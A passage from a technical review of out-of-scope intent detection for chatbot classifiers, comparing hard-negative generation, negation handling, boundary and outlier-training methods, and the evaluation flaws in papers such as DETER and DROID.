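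GPT-3.5 then checked each question twice, first against the intent it was meant to avoid and then against the names of all intents in the dataset. It discarded "How to say the spanish word for hello", which is a translation request. Finally, the researchers read the remaining questions and removed another 47.

| Dataset | Generated | Removed by first check | Removed by second check | Removed by researchers | Kept |
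|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6,000 | 1,558 | 2,164 | 12 | 2,266 |
| BANKING77 | 1,440 | 271 | 427 | 8 | 734 |
| ATIS (air travel) | 640 | 182 | 232 | 6 | 220 |
| SNIPS | 280 | 80 | 105 | 5 | 90 |
| HWU64 (home assistant) | 2,720 | 817 | 1,465 | 16 | 422 |

The totals for CLINC150 and SNIPS work out to 40 questions per intent, or four for each of the ten possible word pairs. At that rate, the 1,440 questions for BANKING77 cover only 36 of its 77 intents.

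Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 sometimes misjudged a question, but they consider it harmless to lose a few valid ones. The checks may still make the test easier, because they remove the questions that were hardest for GPT-3.5 to tell apart from supported requests. The checks also test whether a question is *related* to an intent, which is a broader criterion than belonging to it. A question about when a water bill is due is related to "bill_balance", so the checks could well remove it even if the system didn't support questions about due dates.

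Many of the hard negatives share words with a supported intent but not its topic. GPT-3.5 wrote "how do i find and locate a lost pet" for the intent about finding a lost phone, and "do you know any foreign exchange officers nearby" for a bank's exchange-rate intent. Others are closer in meaning, such as "can i book a reservation for the flight", written for the restaurant-booking intent in SNIPS. The hard negatives mainly test whether a classifier relies on keywords, while withheld banking intents test whether it can distinguish two requests on the same subject.

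### Classifiers trained only on supported requests

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on each dataset's supported intents and scored requests by MSP and by the energy score. For comparison, they used the 1,000 OOS test queries of CLINC150, excluding any that matched a supported intent in the other datasets. The table shows BERT's results with MSP. The last two columns give the share of OOS queries that BERT accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of supported ones.

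| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary OOS | AUROC, hard negatives | Ordinary OOS accepted | Hard negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 96.4% | 81.0% | 20.5% | 63.9% |
| SNIPS | 95.6% | 86.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| CLINC150 | 96.8% | 91.4% | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| ATIS | 96.4% | 95.3% | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| HWU64 | 92.1% | 91.7% | 39.2% | 46.2% |

BERT accepted more hard negatives than ordinary queries on every dataset, but the gap varied greatly. AUROC differed by about a point or less on ATIS and HWU64. HWU64 was difficult even with ordinary queries, and its hard negatives may be unusually easy because the checks removed 84% of the candidates.

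The supported queries, ordinary OOS queries and hard negatives for BANKING77 all come from different sources, so differences in style complicate the comparison. Results on CLINC150 are easier to interpret because Larson and colleagues crowdsourced both its supported and its ordinary OOS queries. GPT-3.5 wrote the hard negatives, and any difference in style should make them easier to detect. BERT was still worse at detecting them than ordinary OOS queries, which suggests that the keywords they share with supported queries raised its confidence.

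On SNIPS, the paper reports a higher area under the precision-recall curve for hard negatives (99.3%) than for ordinary OOS queries (98.2%), although AUROC is nine points lower for hard negatives. Li and colleagues treat supported requests as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted requests that are supported. SNIPS has only 90 hard negatives, far fewer than its ordinary OOS queries, so wrongly accepting them hardly lowers precision. The same imbalance probably explains the reversed results on ATIS and HWU64.

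The paper reports AUROC only for BERT and describes the other two classifiers mostly in words. Their confidence scores were distributed much like BERT's, though the paper shows confidence only in plots, without averages. At the threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests, all three classifiers accepted more hard negatives than ordinary OOS queries on every dataset, with either score. In the BANKING77 plots, BERT's energy scores for hard negatives are also much closer to those for supported queries than its scores for ordinary OOS queries are. Switching from MSP to the energy score therefore does not solve the problem, which is consistent with the theory for requests that strongly activate one intent.

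### Training on hard negatives

Li and colleagues then added an "oos" label to BERT and trained it on ordinary OOS queries, hard negatives or both. They used 80% of each OOS set for training and kept 20% for testing. The confidence score was the highest probability given to any supported intent. These are the AUROC figures:

| Dataset and OOS test queries | No OOS training | Ordinary OOS | Hard negatives | Both |
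|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, ordinary | 96.4% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| BANKING77, hard | 81.0% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| CLINC150, ordinary | 96.8% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| CLINC150, hard | 91.4% | 91.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| ATIS, ordinary | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| ATIS, hard | 95.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| SNIPS, ordinary | 95.6% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS, hard | 86.4% | 91.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
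| HWU64, ordinary | 92.1% | 96.5% | 92.4% | 96.1% |
| HWU64, hard | 91.7% | 92.7% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

Training on ordinary out-of-scope queries only slightly improved the detection of hard negatives on most datasets. On CLINC150, it raised AUROC on hard negatives by 0.2 points, while training on hard negatives raised it by 7.4 points.

However, the near-perfect scores on hard negatives are weak evidence of how well BERT would perform with real users. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test questions, using the same prompt and the same five words per intent. CLINC150 has about 15 hard negatives per intent, so if the researchers split them at random, the training set would typically contain about 12 written for the same intent as any given test question. BERT could have learned that a keyword alone doesn't establish an intent, which would be useful in practice. But it could also have memorised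 which words GPT-3.5 often combines, or learned that general questions such as "what are some tips to" are out of scope. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The one for SNIPS has only 18 questions, a fifth of its hard negatives, so the 99.9% score there could be luck.

The ordinary OOS queries help separate these explanations, because crowd workers wrote them. After training on hard negatives alone, BERT's AUROC on these queries rose on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The 1.3-point gain on CLINC150, which closes about 40% of the gap to a perfect score, is the most informative. Both the supported and OOS queries there are crowdsourced, so recognising GPT-3.5's style would do little to separate them. The larger gains on BANKING77 and ATIS could partly reflect differences in style, because their supported queries come from different collections than the OOS queries.

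BERT therefore learned something beyond the style of GPT-3.5, but the gain on human-written queries is small and uneven. On HWU64, AUROC rose by 6.8 points on hard negatives but only 0.3 on ordinary queries. Most of the ordinary queries are far from a bank's intents, so the 98.9% on BANKING77 doesn't establish that training on GPT-3.5's questions helps with human-written requests that resemble supported ones. A direct test would be to train on these hard negatives and measure detection on withheld intents from the same domain, or on hard negatives written by people. A useful control would be to have GPT-3.5 write supported requests and see whether the trained classifier rejects them because of their style.

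Li and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may be distributed differently from the generated ones. Their approach still has a practical advantage over building artificial outliers by mixing embeddings, because a developer can read each generated sentence and remove any that are in scope.

### When a request and its negation look alike

A customer can also use the words of a supported request to say that they don't want it. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested how embedding models handle negations such as "I don't want to order pizza" compared with implicatures, which only hint at what the speaker wants, such as "I am really hungry". (This is a different group from the one that withheld banking intents.) A food-ordering assistant should act only on the second sentence.

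GPT-4 wrote the negated and indirect requests for the test queries of BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150. Asking it to negate a query could leave the intent unchanged. For example, a question about whether Delta has restrictions on carry-on bags became a question about whether it has *no* restrictions. The researchers therefore wrote negated versions of each intent by hand and had GPT-4 edit the query to match one. For the indirect requests, GPT-3.5 first generated ten situations per intent, and GPT-4 then wrote three sentences for each.

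The main experiment, the triplet test, uses a request u, its negation n, and another request p that has the same intent or hints at it. With D as the cosine distance between two embeddings, the hard and easy versions require

hard: D(u, p) < D(u, n)
easy: D(p, u) < D(p, n).

In the hard version, an encoder succeeds if it places a request, u, closer to another request for the same thing, p, than to its own negation, n. In the easy version, it succeeds if it places p closer to u than to n; p is less likely to share its wording with u or n. The table gives the success rates of four encoders.

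| Encoder | Hard, p has same intent | Easy, p has same intent | Hard, p is indirect | Easy, p is indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 22.6% | 84.8% | 3.9% | 68.9% |
| Intent-Aware Encoder | 24.0% | 84.3% | 3.2% | 67.3% |
| Instructor-base | 19.1% | 86.1% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Instructor-large | 23.4% | 87.5% | 3.6% | 71.0% |

In at least three quarters of the hard cases, the negation was closer to the original request than another request with the same intent was. When the other request was indirect, the encoders failed almost every time.

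Faulty test data can't explain Instructor-large's low success rate of 23.4%. Human annotators judged that 9 of 59 sampled negations (15%) still conveyed the original intent. Even if the model failed on every such case, removing them would raise its success rate only to about 28%.

The better results on the easy version suggest that negation does change the encoders' embeddings, but only slightly. As an invented example, suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with "I want to order a pizza" at 0, its negation at 0.1 and "I need pizza" at −0.5. The encoder fails the hard version because the original is farther from its paraphrase (0.5) than from its negation (0.1). It passes the easy version because the paraphrase is closer to the original (0.5) than to the negation (0.6). Negation moves the embedding away from the paraphrase, but by much less than ordinary rewording moves it.

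Negated requests are a problem for detectors based on nearest-neighbour distance. If the training data include "I want to order a pizza", a threshold loose enough to accept "I need pizza" will usually also accept "I don't want to order pizza". Zhang and colleagues measured distances between embeddings, not how often a detector rejected requests, and they didn't fine-tune the encoders on a particular assistant's intents. A fine-tuned model with the Mahalanobis distance might do better if negation shifts embeddings in a direction along which supported requests vary little, but that is an open question.

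The encoders did much better in a second test, which gave them an explicit alternative. They had to place each negation closer to the name of the negated intent, such as "no need to set alarm", than to the name of the original one. Three of the encoders succeeded on 78% to 82% of negations. Zhang and colleagues report 87.4% for Instructor-large on the full data but about 79% on each half, so one of these figures is probably wrong. They list "i like this song, don't skip it" among the errors. A developer could add negated intents to the system's list, which would also let the assistant give a more suitable reply than the usual message that it can't help.

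The same reliance on wording also makes classifiers miss supported requests that are phrased indirectly. With ten examples per intent, Instructor-large classified 86.2% of ordinary requests correctly but only 34.3% of indirect ones. GPT-4 scored 55.2% on the indirect requests, but it only had to choose from Instructor-large's top five answers plus the correct one. Some indirect requests have more than one reasonable answer. For example, "set the mood please" could be a request for music or for different lighting. Newer models still make this mistake. In the 2026 tests by Löwe and Silcock, GPT-5-mini treated "sorry i missed that" as an apology and rejected it, although the speaker was asking the assistant to repeat itself.

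### Training encoders to notice negation

To improve the encoders, Zhang and colleagues collected about 250,000 utterances from other dialogue datasets. For each, they had Falcon-40B, an open language model, write one sentence that fitted the user's goal and one that didn't. They trained the encoders to move the first closer to the original utterance and the second farther away. On half of the test data, Instructor-large's success rate in the hard test rose from 23.4% to 51.1% with same-intent requests and from 3.3% to 20.4% with indirect ones. Its accuracy on ordinary requests, with ten examples per intent, rose by one percentage point to 87.2%.

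This is better evidence of real learning than Li and colleagues' results on hard negatives, because Falcon generated the training sentences and a different model generated the test negations. An encoder that had only learned patterns specific to Falcon's output would have gained little. Even after training, however, the negation was closer to the original request about half the time.

The gains also depended on which of Falcon's examples were used in training. In tests on the other half of the data, training without its negative examples lowered the hard-test success rate from 22.5% to 16.7%. Training without its positive examples raised the success rate to 56.7% but cut ordinary accuracy from 86.1% to 83.0%. One prompt asked Falcon what the user would *not* want, and the researchers used the answers as positive examples. Dropping that prompt alone raised the success rate from 36.9% to 54.8%,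 presumably because those sentences had taught the encoder to ignore words such as "don't".

### Look-alike tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer tests examine general embedding models instead of intent classifiers. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also requires a model to choose between a paraphrase and a negated sentence. Larger models generally handled negation better, although in one family the smaller model did better. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in models that match text to sound recordings. Two model families placed a negated query at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase. In the larger model, WAVE-7B, adding or removing a negation changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing the sound named in the query. These models search audio, so the figures can't be applied to a bank's assistant, but the pattern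 matches the earlier results on intents.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) extends the triplet test to other edits that change a sentence's meaning while keeping most of its structure. It also measures AUROC over all pairs of sentences, which is closer to what a detector has to do. An encoder can rank each triplet correctly and still have no single threshold that works for all requests, because two paraphrases in one triplet may be farther apart than a request and its altered version in another.

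*OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of chatbots built on large language models, separates off-topic questions that are related to the chatbot's domain from unrelated ones. One related question, put to a children's nutrition service, is which blood test result confirms diabetes in adults. The benchmark also includes a prompt for disguising off-topic questions by placing them inside a long role-play about the chatbot's own work. For a finance chatbot, the question might appear as a task about classifying transaction codes. These disguised questions represent a user deliberately trying to get past the restriction, whereas GPT-3.5's question about a lost pet is an honest request that happens to share words with a supported one. Success on one kind of test therefore doesn't guarantee success on the other.

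## Experiments that train the classifier to reject

Li and colleagues could train BERT to reject look-alikes because GPT-3.5 had written thousands of them. Most other research on training for rejection starts without real out-of-scope requests. Some methods learn a boundary around each supported intent, some pull the requests of each intent closer together, and others train on artificial outliers. In published results, these methods usually score well above a plain confidence threshold, but the standard test is a poor measure of how they handle look-alikes.

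### Withholding intents at random

*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) follows the usual protocol, which keeps a random 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents as supported, or "known", and removes the rest from the training data. In the test, all the withheld intents count as one OOS class. The paper reports overall accuracy, the F1 for the OOS class (OOS F1) and the average F1 over the supported intents (known F1), each averaged over ten runs. The datasets are BANKING77, CLINC150 and StackOverflow, which contains technical question titles in 20 classes.

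Random selection mixes near and far requests in proportions that nobody controls. The due-date question is near only in runs that keep "bill_balance". That is about a quarter of the runs that withhold "bill_due" when 25% of CLINC150's intents are known, and about three quarters when 75% are known. A single OOS score averages over near and far requests, so it doesn't show whether a method has improved on far requests but got worse on near ones.

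As in the CLINC150 tests, the share of OOS queries affects the scores. With 25% of intents known, 2,320 of BANKING77's 3,080 test queries are OOS, so a system that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 75% and an OOS F1 of 86%. With 75% known, the same system's OOS F1 would be only 40%. The OOS F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the known F1.

### A learned boundary around each intent

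Zhang, Xu and Lin's method, adaptive decision boundary (ADB), first fine-tunes BERT on the supported intents and computes the centre c of each intent's embeddings. It then learns a radius Δ for each intent by minimising

L = (1/N) Σᵢ | ‖zᵢ − c(yᵢ)‖ − Δ(yᵢ) |,

where zᵢ is the embedding of training request i and yᵢ is its intent. The paper writes the same loss as two cases, one for requests inside the boundary and one for those outside. The system rejects a request that falls outside every boundary and otherwise chooses the nearest centre. It needs no OOS examples and no hand-picked threshold.

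The radius that minimises an average absolute difference is the median distance, which would leave half of an intent's training requests outside their own boundary. But Zhang and colleagues describe the learned radius as large enough to contain most known requests, and their results agree. A system that rejected half of the supported requests could not have a known F1 above 67%, and theirs reaches 86% on BANKING77 with 75% of intents known. They don't explain the discrepancy, which may arise because BERT's training adds random noise that spreads out the embeddings.

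Even the median radius would accept the water-bill question from the earlier two-dimensional example. That question lies 0.51 from the centre of "bill_balance", while half of the intent's own requests lie more than 0.70 away. A radius small enough to exclude the question would also reject more than half of the supported requests for "bill_balance".

ADB's reported advantage over MSP is partly due to a weak baseline. With 75% of BANKING77's intents known, ADB had an OOS F1 of 66.5%, against 39.2% for MSP. But the MSP threshold was fixed at 0.5, and earlier experiments showed that recall depends strongly on the threshold. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extended ADB to DA-ADB, which gives more weight in training to requests that lie almost as close to a second intent as to the first. This raised OOS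 F1 on BANKING77 by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Pulling each intent's requests together

Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, change the embeddings instead of the boundary. Before ordinary fine-tuning, they train the encoder to minimise

L = −Σᵢ 1/(Nᵢ − 1) Σⱼ log [exp(sᵢ·sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sᵢ·sₖ/τ)].

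sᵢ is the embedding of request i, j runs over the other requests in the training batch with the same intent, and k runs over every request in the batch except i. Nᵢ is the number of requests in the batch with i's intent, and τ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to similarity. Suppose a request has a similarity of 0.8 to one request with the same intent, and of 0.6 and 0.1 to two requests with other intents. With τ at 0.1, its loss is 0.13. Lowering the 0.6 similarity to 0.3 cuts the loss to 0.01.

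On CLINC150, this training reduced the average spread within an intent by about a fifth. With a distance-based detector in both cases, BERT's recall on the dataset's own 1,000 OOS queries rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. The gains were larger with less training data. A smaller network trained on a tenth of the in-scope data improved its OOS F1 from 42.2% to 50.1%.

Packing each intent's examples more tightly leaves more empty space between intents, which helps if unsupported requests land there. But the loss contrasts only supported intents. If the encoder treats the question about a due date as another "bill_balance" request, tightening that intent may also pull the question closer to its examples.

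### A class for artificial outliers

Zhan and colleagues add a (K+1)th class to the classifier and fill it with two kinds of artificial outlier. They create "hard" outliers by mixing the embeddings of two requests with different intents:

h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂,

with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "easy" outliers are sentences from other corpora: SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about encyclopaedia passages, and the Yelp and IMDB review collections. Each training batch contains roughly four mixed outliers and one foreign sentence for every supported request. The finished classifier rejects a request when the extra class gets the highest score, so it needs no threshold.

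If the centre of "bill_balance" is at (3, 0), as before, and that of "transfer" is at (0, 3), an equal mix of the two lies at (1.5, 1.5), far from both intents. A mix of nine parts "bill_balance" to one part "transfer" lies at (2.7, 0.3). Training labels this point OOS, even though about 31% of real "bill_balance" requests lie farther from their centre by Mahalanobis distance. The water-bill question, at (3.5, 0.1), is on the other side of "bill_balance" from "transfer". Mixes of individual requests scatter more widely than mixes of centres, but nothing directs them towards that question.

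Mixing the embeddings of two supported intents may produce a point that resembles an ambiguous supported request, such as "move money for the gas bill", more than an unsupported one. The mixed points also stay within the subspace that the supported embeddings span, while Podolskiy and colleagues found that many out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 stand out because their embeddings fall outside it.

Even so, the mixed outliers were far more useful than the foreign sentences. These are the OOS F1 scores that Zhan and colleagues report on CLINC150:

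| Intents known | Foreign sentences only | Mixed embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

The mixes probably help by teaching the classifier to accept a request only when it is clearly inside one intent, which they can do without resembling real OOS requests. But on BANKING77, accuracy fell markedly when each batch had 5,000 mixes instead of the default 400, and Zhan and colleagues suspect that some of them fell within supported intents.

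Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, found direct evidence of this problem in another kind of artificial outlier, made by replacing phrases in supported requests. Crowd workers checked 1,000 of these, and up to 39% still expressed a supported intent. The researchers' remedy is to divide each outlier's label between OOS and the intents of similar examples:

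label(x) = 0.11 · OOS + 0.89 · Σⱼ aⱼ · label(xⱼ),

where the weights aⱼ add up to one and are larger for more similar examples. If 70% of the weight falls on "bill_balance" requests and 30% on other outliers, the new label is 62% "bill_balance" and 38% OOS. Two classifiers then refine these labels by training each other.

With 25% of BANKING77's intents known, this raised the OOS F1 with mixed outliers from 84.9% to 91.5%, and the F1 on known intents from 72.1% to 77.7%. With 50% known, OOS F1 rose by only 1.1 points. Using foreign sentences alone gave an OOS F1 of 14.9% in the 25% test, far below the 86% from rejecting every request. Training a classifier to reject film reviews evidently does little to help it recognise an unsupported banking question.

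### DETER and DROID

Two later systems have much higher reported scores. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) introduced DETER, which Rashwan and colleagues extended in October 2025 as DROID. Both systems feed each request to two frozen encoders: the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a general-purpose model, and TSDAE, which is trained on unlabelled text to recover sentences from corrupted copies. A small network with about 1.5 million trainable parameters combines the two embeddings and assigns the request to one of K intents or to OOS. Its training data includes mixed embeddings and SQuAD questions, typically 500 of each, and it rejects any request whose top probability is below 0.7.

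The table compares the two papers' results on BANKING77 with the baseline scores that both cite for earlier methods. The rows for rejecting everything are calculated from the make-up of each test set.

| Method | OOS F1, 25% known | Known F1, 25% known | OOS F1, 75% known | Known F1, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BANKING77 queries only* | | | | |
| Reject everything | 85.9% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
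| MSP, threshold 0.5 | 39.4% | 50.5% | 46.1% | 85.0% |
| Mixed outliers (re-run) | 82.7% | 67.7% | 59.9% | 85.1% |
| ADB | 85.1% | 70.9% | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| DA-ADB | 86.6% | 73.1% | 69.4% | 85.9% |
| *With 1,200 CLINC150 OOS queries added* | | | | |
| Reject everything | 90.3% | 0% | 62.8% | 0% |
| DETER | 97.9% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 87.9% |
| DROID | 96.6% | 85.0% | 91.2% | 89.1% |

The scores for DETER and DROID aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier methods because the test sets differ. DETER and DROID add CLINC150's 1,200 OOS queries to every test set, including those for BANKING77 and StackOverflow. The earlier methods' scores come from Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper, whose BANKING77 test set contains only banking queries. Most of the added queries have little to do with banking.

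By a rough calculation, the 1,200 added queries could account for about 17 of the 24 points between DA-ADB and DETER. If DA-ADB's precision and recall on OOS queries are equal in the 75% test, both are 69.4%. If it also rejected 95% of the added queries, its OOS F1 would rise to 86% without any change to the detector.

The added queries can't explain DETER's higher known F1, because accepting any of them would lower it. Better embeddings may be the reason, since the earlier methods all used BERT. The training data may also have included the withheld intents. The DETER paper states that "unselected intents" and synthetic outliers served as OOS examples outside the test. Rashwan and colleagues list 6,884 BANKING77 queries from withheld intents in the training column of their data table, although their text says these intents were held out for the test. If either system trained on queries from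 the withheld intents, its score measures how well it recognises intents it has already seen. The papers' descriptions are too inconsistent to settle this, but DETER's code is public and could be checked.

One of DROID's ablations (tests that change one component at a time) adds to the doubt. Rashwan and colleagues varied the number of artificial outliers from ten to 1,000 of each kind and report that OOS F1 on CLINC150 and BANKING77 was typically 95% to 98%, even with few outliers. We would expect the number of outliers to matter this little if the classifier had other OOS examples, though good embeddings could also explain it. In their encoder comparison, which used 100 outliers of each kind and all the labelled data, scores on BANKING77 were also lower, between 86% and 94%.

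DETER's encoder ablation on BANKING77 may overstate the benefit of training the encoder, because the unlabelled training text and the added OOS queries both come from CLINC150. With 25% of intents known, training TSDAE on that text gave a known F1 of 87.5% and an OOS F1 of 97.9%. Without that training, the scores were 65.6% and 89.8%, and USE alone scored 52.7% and 90.0%. The last two OOS scores are slightly below the 90.3% from rejecting every query. CLINC150 includes banking requests, so some of the gain may be genuine transfer, but the trained encoder may also partly separate queries by their source dataset.

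DROID's threshold also depended on OOS examples. Rashwan and colleagues write that they tuned it only on supported requests, but their validation set included 221 foreign sentences. Those sentences must have influenced the choice, because on supported requests alone, no threshold can do better than zero, which rejects nothing. In their ablation, removing the threshold lowered OOS F1 on CLINC150 and left known F1 about the same.

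The baseline scores may be unreliable too. In the 2022 re-run, Zhan and colleagues' method had an OOS F1 of 52.2% on StackOverflow with 25% of classes known, against 74.9% in the original paper. The description of the re-run mentions only mixed embeddings, so the re-run may have left out the foreign sentences. The DETER and DROID papers both compare their results with the lower figure. DROID's table also repeats MSP's CLINC150 scores in the StackOverflow rows, which looks like a copying error.

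### What the results reveal about near requests

None of these studies reports results for near OOS requests separately. Zhan and colleagues label their training outliers "hard" or "easy", but not their test queries. DETER and DROID each test on withheld banking intents together with CLINC150 queries, which are mostly far OOS. Both papers report only combined scores, although separate ones would have been easy to give.

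The closest substitute is the older BANKING77 test, where every OOS query concerns banking. With 75% of intents known, DA-ADB's OOS F1 was 69.4% on BANKING77 and 86.0% on CLINC150. Part of this 17-point gap comes from the larger share of OOS queries in the CLINC150 test. If DA-ADB's precision and recall on BANKING77 are again equal, it rejects 69% of OOS queries and 10% of supported ones. At those rates, its OOS F1 on CLINC150's mix of queries would be 75%, which leaves about 11 points of the gap. Greater similarity between supported and unsupported requests probably explains some of those points, and BANKING77's label errors and overlapping intents may explain others.

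Researchers could separate these causes without training new models. For each run, they could report recall for every withheld intent and list the supported intent most similar to it. They could then compare runs in which that similar intent was supported with runs in which it was also withheld.

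## Changes of meaning and changes of style, in text and in images

A test that mixes new meanings with new styles hides which kind a detector misses, just as a combined score for near and far requests does. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* separates meaning from style as far as real text allows. On news articles from categories absent in training, Arora and colleagues found that a classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for a language model's likelihood. When they trained on film reviews and tested on reviews of businesses, confidence fell to 57.5% and likelihood rose to 98.7%. An intent classifier needs to detect new categories like those in the news test. The business reviews are more like requests that customers phrase in slang, because their style was unfamiliar but the classifier still labelled 94.4% of them correctly.

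### Confidence and likelihood on fourteen pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on labelled data and used MSP as the confidence score. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of about the same size, on the same texts and scored each test text by its average likelihood per token.

Two pairs of datasets test new classes, one with HuffPost news articles and the other with Wikipedia texts from DBPedia. The other twelve keep the task and change the source of the text. In six of these, the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, using sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and reviews of businesses (Yelp). In the remaining six, the task is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, using SNLI, MNLI and RTE. The table gives AUROC for a selection of the pairs.

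| Training data | Outside data | Confidence | Likelihood | Word-count "oracle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New classes* | | | | |
| News, 5 categories | News, 36 other categories | 78.9% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other classes | 88.8% | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| *New source* | | | | |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
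| RTE | SNLI | 45.1% | 81.2% | 99.7% |
| MNLI | RTE | 76.5% | 68.0% | 96.7% |

Likelihood did better than confidence on eleven of the twelve changes of source, with an average AUROC of 88% compared with 67%. The exception was MNLI against RTE.

Confidence was poor at detecting texts from a new source mainly when the classifier remained accurate on them. In the five pairs where accuracy on the new source fell by more than six points, the AUROC of confidence was between 76% and 86%. In the seven pairs where accuracy fell less or rose, it was between 45% and 67%. The RTE classifier was more accurate on SNLI (82.0%) than on its own test data (75.1%), so high confidence there was justified. Arora and colleagues also tested twenty pairs of genres within MNLI, such as fiction against travel writing, where the classifiers remained accurate and the AUROC of confidence was between 45% and 59%. They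 suggest that adapting the model to new sources may be more useful than detecting texts from them.

Their evidence on new classes is more limited because it comes from only two datasets. On DBPedia, the ranking also depends on the measure. Confidence had the higher AUROC, but likelihood had the lower false alarm rate at 95% recall, though it was still 78.3%. The news split may also contain unfair cases because the dataset has categories with nearly the same meaning, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", and a split by frequency can place them on opposite sides.

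In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues started with 40 supported news categories and moved them to the outside data ten at a time. Confidence detected the outside articles better as more categories moved. They attribute this to a larger semantic shift, but the classifier also had fewer supported categories to confuse, which could improve detection by itself. On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues likewise found that RoBERTa's confidence detected out-of-scope requests better than a likelihood ratio did, although the two scores came from different kinds of model.

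The "oracle" in the last column was meant to estimate the best achievable result. It is a logistic regression on word counts, trained on 80% of the test texts, labelled as inside or outside, and tested on the rest. On news it scored 72.0%, almost seven points below a classifier that had never seen an outside article, so it is not a true upper bound. It ignores word order and lacks RoBERTa's pretraining. The oracle is more useful as a rough measure of how much the vocabulary differs. It scored at least 96.7% on every change of source, so the words alone are nearly enough to identify the source. The news categories share much more vocabulary, as do a bank's supported and unsupported requests.

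### Small edits that defeat both scores

Arora and colleagues also used challenge sets that other researchers had written to expose weaknesses in classifiers. For one set, annotators reversed the sentiment of IMDB reviews with as few changes as possible. Confidence separated the edited reviews from the originals with an AUROC of 63.7%, and likelihood did so with 53.5%. To catch 95% of the edited reviews, a system using confidence would have to reject 82.8% of the originals.

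The paper counts these edits as semantic shift, but an edited review is still positive or negative, so it belongs to a supported class. If the classifier labels it correctly, accepting it is not an error. The result is still relevant to unsupported requests that resemble supported ones, because an edit can reverse the correct answer and leave both scores almost unchanged. If a bank supports only one of two intents, an edit that changes the supported intent to the other makes the request unsupported. Extending this result from film reviews to intents is an inference, though. IMDB reviews are long, so a few edited words are a small share of the text, and one changed word in a six-word request might be easier to detect.

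The other challenge sets test classifiers trained on MNLI.

| Challenge set | How it differs from ordinary examples | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Templates whose two sentences share words, but the second doesn't follow from the first | 55.0% | 98.3% |
| Word overlap | The phrase "and true is true" added | 61.7% | 42.4% |
| Length mismatch | The same phrase added five times | 51.6% | 19.6% |
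| Antonym | A word replaced by its opposite | 55.3% | 4.5% |
| Numerical reasoning | Inferences that depend on numbers | 75.8% | 27.5% |

An AUROC of 4.5% means the language model ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The antonym examples repeat most of one sentence in the next, and language models give repeated text a high probability. A likelihood detector would therefore be poor at detecting an out-of-scope request that changes one word of a supported request. Confidence failed on HANS because the classifier had learned to treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from another. A classifier that treats "water bill" as evidence for "bill_balance" makes a similar mistake.

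After training on IMDB, RoBERTa-large detected Yelp reviews much better than the smaller version did, but the two models scored about the same on new classes, which were news categories withheld from training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger model represents more background features. This may not help an intent classifier, because it would make confidence more sensitive to style.

### Embeddings before and after fine-tuning

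Uppaal and colleagues asked whether a detector needs fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa without fine-tuning to compute embeddings, then measured the distance from each test text to the supported training texts. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the supported classes for ten passes through the data. "Neighbour" is the distance to the nearest training texts.

| Supported texts | Outside texts | Neighbour, not tuned | Neighbour, tuned | Mahalanobis, not tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned |
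|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100% | 92.2% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150's OOS queries | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 96.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.7% | 86.5% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| News, some categories | News, other categories | 81.6% | 92.5% | 55.0% | 87.7% |

The top two rows are far shifts. 20 Newsgroups consists of posts to online discussion groups, which look nothing like questions typed to a voice assistant. The out-of-scope queries of CLINC150 are therefore trivial to detect when the supported texts come from 20 Newsgroups, but much harder when the supported texts are other requests to an assistant.

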